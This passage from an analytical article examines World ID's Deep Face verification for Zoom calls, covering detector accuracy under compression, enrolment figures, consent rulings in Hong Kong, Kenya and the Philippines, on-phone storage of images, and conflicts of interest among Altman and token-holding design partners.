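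Video calls are also compressed, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that heavy compression lowered the average score of 15 detectors by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the test set. In the worst case, the average fell from 68% to 45%. A newer detector did better, averaging above 92% on compressed video, according to *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026). But that test stopped at a compression setting of 28, while the one in *SynthForensics* went up to 40. Higher settings mean a poorer picture, and a call over a bad connection may be closer to 40.

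Almost all of this evidence comes from recordings, so it is more relevant to the Arup fraud, where the criminals had recorded the meeting in advance, than to a deepfake that answers questions. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none that dealt mainly with live video. None of the 13 widely cited benchmarks tested it either. Raza's search terms found few papers from security conferences, so a small number of papers on live video probably do exist.

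One exception is *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025). The researchers built their own video-calling app, tracked where real people and live deepfakes looked during two-person conversations, and told them apart with 82.5% accuracy. That would be too low for routine screening. If the detector erred equally often on real and fake callers, and one caller in 1,000 was fake, it would wrongly flag about 175 real people for every fake caller. The researchers warn that it could also mistake people with strabismus (misaligned eyes) for deepfakes.

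Detection still has practical advantages over Deep Face. It can examine callers who don't use World, keep running after the first minute of a call, and check audio. Pindrop's tool for Zoom meetings checks for synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*, whereas Deep Face, as Zoom describes it, compares only images. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pindrop and two other firms, Netarx and Onecom, were adding continuous fraud detection to live conversations.

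Deep Face still has to keep up with improving fakes to some extent, because it relies on the phone's liveness check. There is good reason to expect that check to do better than a detector on a call, since World's own app takes the picture and can use it before compression. But without published error rates, nobody outside the company can say which method stops more fakes on a live call.

### Moynahan's objections

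The most detailed criticism from a competitor comes from Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, which sells its own protection against deepfakes. He accepts that companies struggle to authenticate people online, but he calls World's product a "crypto-native, consumer-focused, hardware-dependent, single-modality, point-in-time verification system", according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. He argues that a boardroom does not face the same threats as a teenager in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens, and that companies should not rely on a network built for the teenager.

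Moynahan gains if companies buy from GetReal instead, but he could still be right. His strongest criticism is that the check is "point-in-time". A check at the start of a call cannot cover the rest of it, and the Human badge can remain for weeks after the call. It is also fair to call the Zoom check "single-modality", since it relies on the face. His argument from World's origins is weaker, because a system that started with consumers and cryptocurrency could still work well in a company, and testing would show whether it does.

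In its announcement of a partnership with DocuSign, World bases its case for business use on the 2026 upgrade. A World ID no longer depends on a single device, companies can replace keys after a compromise, and users can recover a lost credential. These changes improve how a security department can handle lost and stolen credentials, but they don't address Moynahan's strongest objection, which is about what happens on the call after an honest check.

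Zoom backs both deepfake detection and face matching. It presented its own detector on 10 March 2026, five weeks before it announced the partnership with World, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Zoom introduces real-time voice translation and deepfake detection for video calls*. The detector alerts participants in real time to synthetic audio or video, according to a company release in AAP's *Zoom expands enterprise agentic AI platform to orchestrate workflows*. Zoom says trust "cannot rely on a single method". It has a commercial reason to offer both, but the advice is sound, because an attacker who has stolen a session with an active badge might still trigger the detector, and one whose deepfake the detector misses might still fail the face match.

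### How many callers could show a badge

A badge helps only if the person on the other end has enrolled. The Next Web reported that World had around 18 million verified users and roughly 1,500 active Orbs in April 2026. Fortune (2026) still put the number of users at nearly 18 million in June, and there appears to be no newer public count of Orbs. Fewer than 18 million people can use Deep Face, because some early users have no Orb image on their phones. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the number of users in North America at about 1.1 million. That is well under 1% of the population, so almost no new client of a New York bank would be able to provide a badge.

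World has grown much more slowly than it planned. In May 2025, it had 12 million verified users and wanted to install 7,500 Orbs in the United States by the end of the year, according to Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball*. Eleven months later, it had a fifth that many Orbs worldwide.

Forrester expected the shortage of Orbs to cause "massive lines", but the growth figures suggest that weak demand is as much of a problem. If there were around 1,500 Orbs throughout, six million new users in eleven months is about a dozen per Orb per day, though some Orbs may be much busier than others. World is trying to bring Orbs closer to users, and has a service that takes them to groups. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity told Axios that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within about five to ten minutes of an Orb.

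Forrester also doubts that the extra hardware is necessary, because other identity checks already test for a live person with an ordinary phone. World replies that more than half of the world's population has no digitally verifiable identity document. That matters if the aim is to enrol everyone on Earth, but much less to an American bank, because most of its staff and customers have a passport or driving licence. Zoom users can also get a badge without an Orb. According to its Zoom App Marketplace listing, *RealityCheck* marks each participant's video with their authentication status, though it works only with the login system of its maker, Beyond Identity. It therefore also has to be set up in advance, but a company's IT department can do that by itself.

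Low public enrolment in World ID matters less for calls within one company, because an employer can enrol its finance department in a few days with an Orb in the office. Enrolment would have covered the call at Arup, where everyone on the screen was supposedly a colleague. It wouldn't cover a criminal who poses as a supplier with new bank details, unless the supplier had enrolled too.

Reviewers mostly see the product in this narrower role. Devlin (2026), in *Zoom, Tools for Humanity Partner to Tackle AI Impersonation and Deep Fakes*, calls the visit to an Orb "a notable onboarding hurdle" that will probably keep the check out of casual meetings, but considers it a reasonable requirement for approving large transfers. The Next Web likewise expects detectors to remain the practical choice for most meetings. Devlin also suggests that workers may learn to look for the badge as they once learned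 to look for the padlock in a web browser. That comparison should worry World, because many people took the padlock to mean that a website was honest when it showed only that the connection was encrypted, and fraudsters got padlocks for their own sites.

There is little evidence yet of regular use. According to Torpey, World named five design partners, companies that help to shape a product by trying it early, at the October launch: the investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds, the video-meeting company OpenExchange and the security company Outtake. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, points out that World named no bank that was using the product, although it had designed the package for banks. In Nusca's newsletter, Jeff John Roberts describes Bain Capital and VanEck as adopting the technology, but Torpey cites The Block as saying that partners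 are exploring it. The more cautious description is safer until a partner reports how many employees have enrolled and how often they use the check.

### Orbs in the office

In its sales deck, World offers to set up an Orb at a client's premises "so that any employee can verify their World ID", according to Torpey. VanEck was already testing one in April. A World spokesperson told Fortune that the financial firms would keep Orbs in their offices to sign up employees who had not enrolled before.

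The word "can" suggests that employees have a choice, but how free that choice is depends on what happens to those who refuse. If an employer requires the Deep Face Waiting Room for every call about payments, someone in the finance department without a World ID cannot join those calls and so cannot do part of the job. World and its partners appear to have no public policy on what that person should do instead. An employer could easily make it possible to refuse, for example by letting the employee confirm a payment by phone, using a number the company already has on file.

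Three rulings against World bear on this question, though none of them concerned a workplace. Torpey summarises them:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning, after finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court told the Worldcoin companies to erase biometric data from people in Kenya, because they had obtained consent by handing out WLD, the project's token.
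- In October 2025 the Philippines' National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order, because it considered the tokens an "undue influence" that made users' consent invalid.

The Kenyan and Philippine rulings are about payment, so an employer that offers no tokens could argue that they don't apply. But the rulings reason that people do not consent freely when someone uses a benefit to overcome their reluctance, and a salary is a far stronger inducement than a few tokens. Whether a court would extend that reasoning to an employer depends on the country's law and on how much pressure the employer applies.

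Hong Kong's objection would remain even if every employee were happy to enrol, because it concerns whether World needs the images. The case for iris images is particularly weak for an employer. World scans irises to make sure that nobody enrols twice, but a company already knows how many people it employs and who they are. The Zoom check itself uses only the face photograph. World could answer that the Orb's sensors make enrolment harder to fake. That is a reason to use a secure camera, but it doesn't explain why an employer's system needs to compare an employee's iris with those of 18 million strangers. World could also answer that employees can use their World ID elsewhere, which may well appeal to them but isn't a reason for an employer to require the scan.

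### Images that stay on the phone

World's main reply to privacy concerns is that the images stay on the user's phone. If the system works as described, this is a substantial protection, because thieves could not steal everyone's pictures from a central database and employers would not receive their employees' scans.

Storing the pictures on the user's phone doesn't settle the question of consent. Someone who felt unable to refuse still had to stand in front of the Orb, wherever the pictures went afterwards. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, before World introduced storage on the phone, so that case presumably concerned data from the older system. But the Philippine regulator still found the consent invalid in an order issued more than a year after the change.

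The reply also covers only the images, not the iris codes that World derives from them. World told Forrester that three outside parties hold encrypted pieces of these codes, and that technical barriers and contracts prevent them from reading the data or sharing it with one another. Privacy Guides argues that an iris code is still personal data, because a new scan of the same person can be matched with it. Splitting the code among several parties makes misuse harder, but it doesn't let an employee who leaves the company withdraw their iris data from the system.

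Privacy Guides adds that the pictures are only as safe as the phone that holds them. This may matter more at work than at home, because if the employer owns the phone, its IT department may be able to install software on it or wipe it. World's encryption would then have to protect the images from the employer as well as from thieves. Employees would have good reason to ask for the right to use their own phone, or to refuse to put a work credential on it.

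One of the site's criticisms may be out of date. In May 2025, it objected that World encouraged people to share their images with Tools for Humanity to improve its software. The company later stated in its retention policy that only the user keeps a copy.

The legal risk differs by place and customer. According to The Next Web, a Wall Street trading desk might accept it for a $100 million deal, but a European public body almost certainly would not.

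### Who gains if World ID spreads

Critics objected to Altman's roles at both OpenAI and World before the Sora 2 video app came out. In May 2025, Privacy Guides described his position as "selling the problem and selling the solution". It also quoted the cryptocurrency critic Molly White, who had made the same complaint in 2023, when the concern was mainly about bots and lost jobs.

Altman has rejected the charge, and some evidence supports him. None of the seven video models that Shykula and colleagues used to fool detectors and people came from OpenAI. They came from Alibaba, Google, SpaceXAI, KlingAI, Tencent and Lightricks, and three were open models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Companies would need protection from deepfakes even if OpenAI had never released Sora. Altman still has a conflict of interest, because better fakes increase demand for World ID, and Biometric Update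 reported in April that World plans to charge apps a fee to prove that their users are human. Detection companies also profit from fear of deepfakes, but their chief executives do not usually run a leading AI laboratory.

One of the five design partners, the product's first customers, has bought WLD, and so has an affiliate of another, which raises a more specific doubt. Bain Capital Crypto, the crypto arm of Bain Capital, bought WLD in a $135 million token sale in May 2025, according to Torpey. Pantera Capital led a $52.5 million sale in July 2026, and Bain Capital Crypto took part again. Torpey reports no such purchases by the other three partners, VanEck Funds, OpenExchange and Outtake.

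Holders of WLD may profit if more companies use World ID, and they have reason to want a recovery because the token had lost around 95% of its peak value by October. Bain and Pantera's use of the Zoom tool is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than a purchase by a company with no financial interest in World. It doesn't show that they chose the tool for the sake of the token, since both would also lose money to a successful fraud, and investors often try out the products they back.

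Sada responds to questions of trust by pointing to World's open-source code. He also distances the project from much of the crypto industry: "I think 90% of the crypto space is BS, but 10% is profound." Outsiders can look for flaws in the published code and check whether it handles images as World promises, provided that the Orbs and phones run the same code. Privacy Guides, otherwise a harsh critic, credits World for its security audits and released code. But the published code covers only part of the system and apparently doesn't include Face Auth.

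Even if World made all its code public, outsiders could use it to check where a picture goes, but not whether Bain Capital would have tried the product without a stake in the token or whether Altman's two companies benefit from each other. World does not appear to have replied publicly to the point about token purchases. The most convincing reply would be published results from a bank that owns no WLD and pays to use the Zoom tool.
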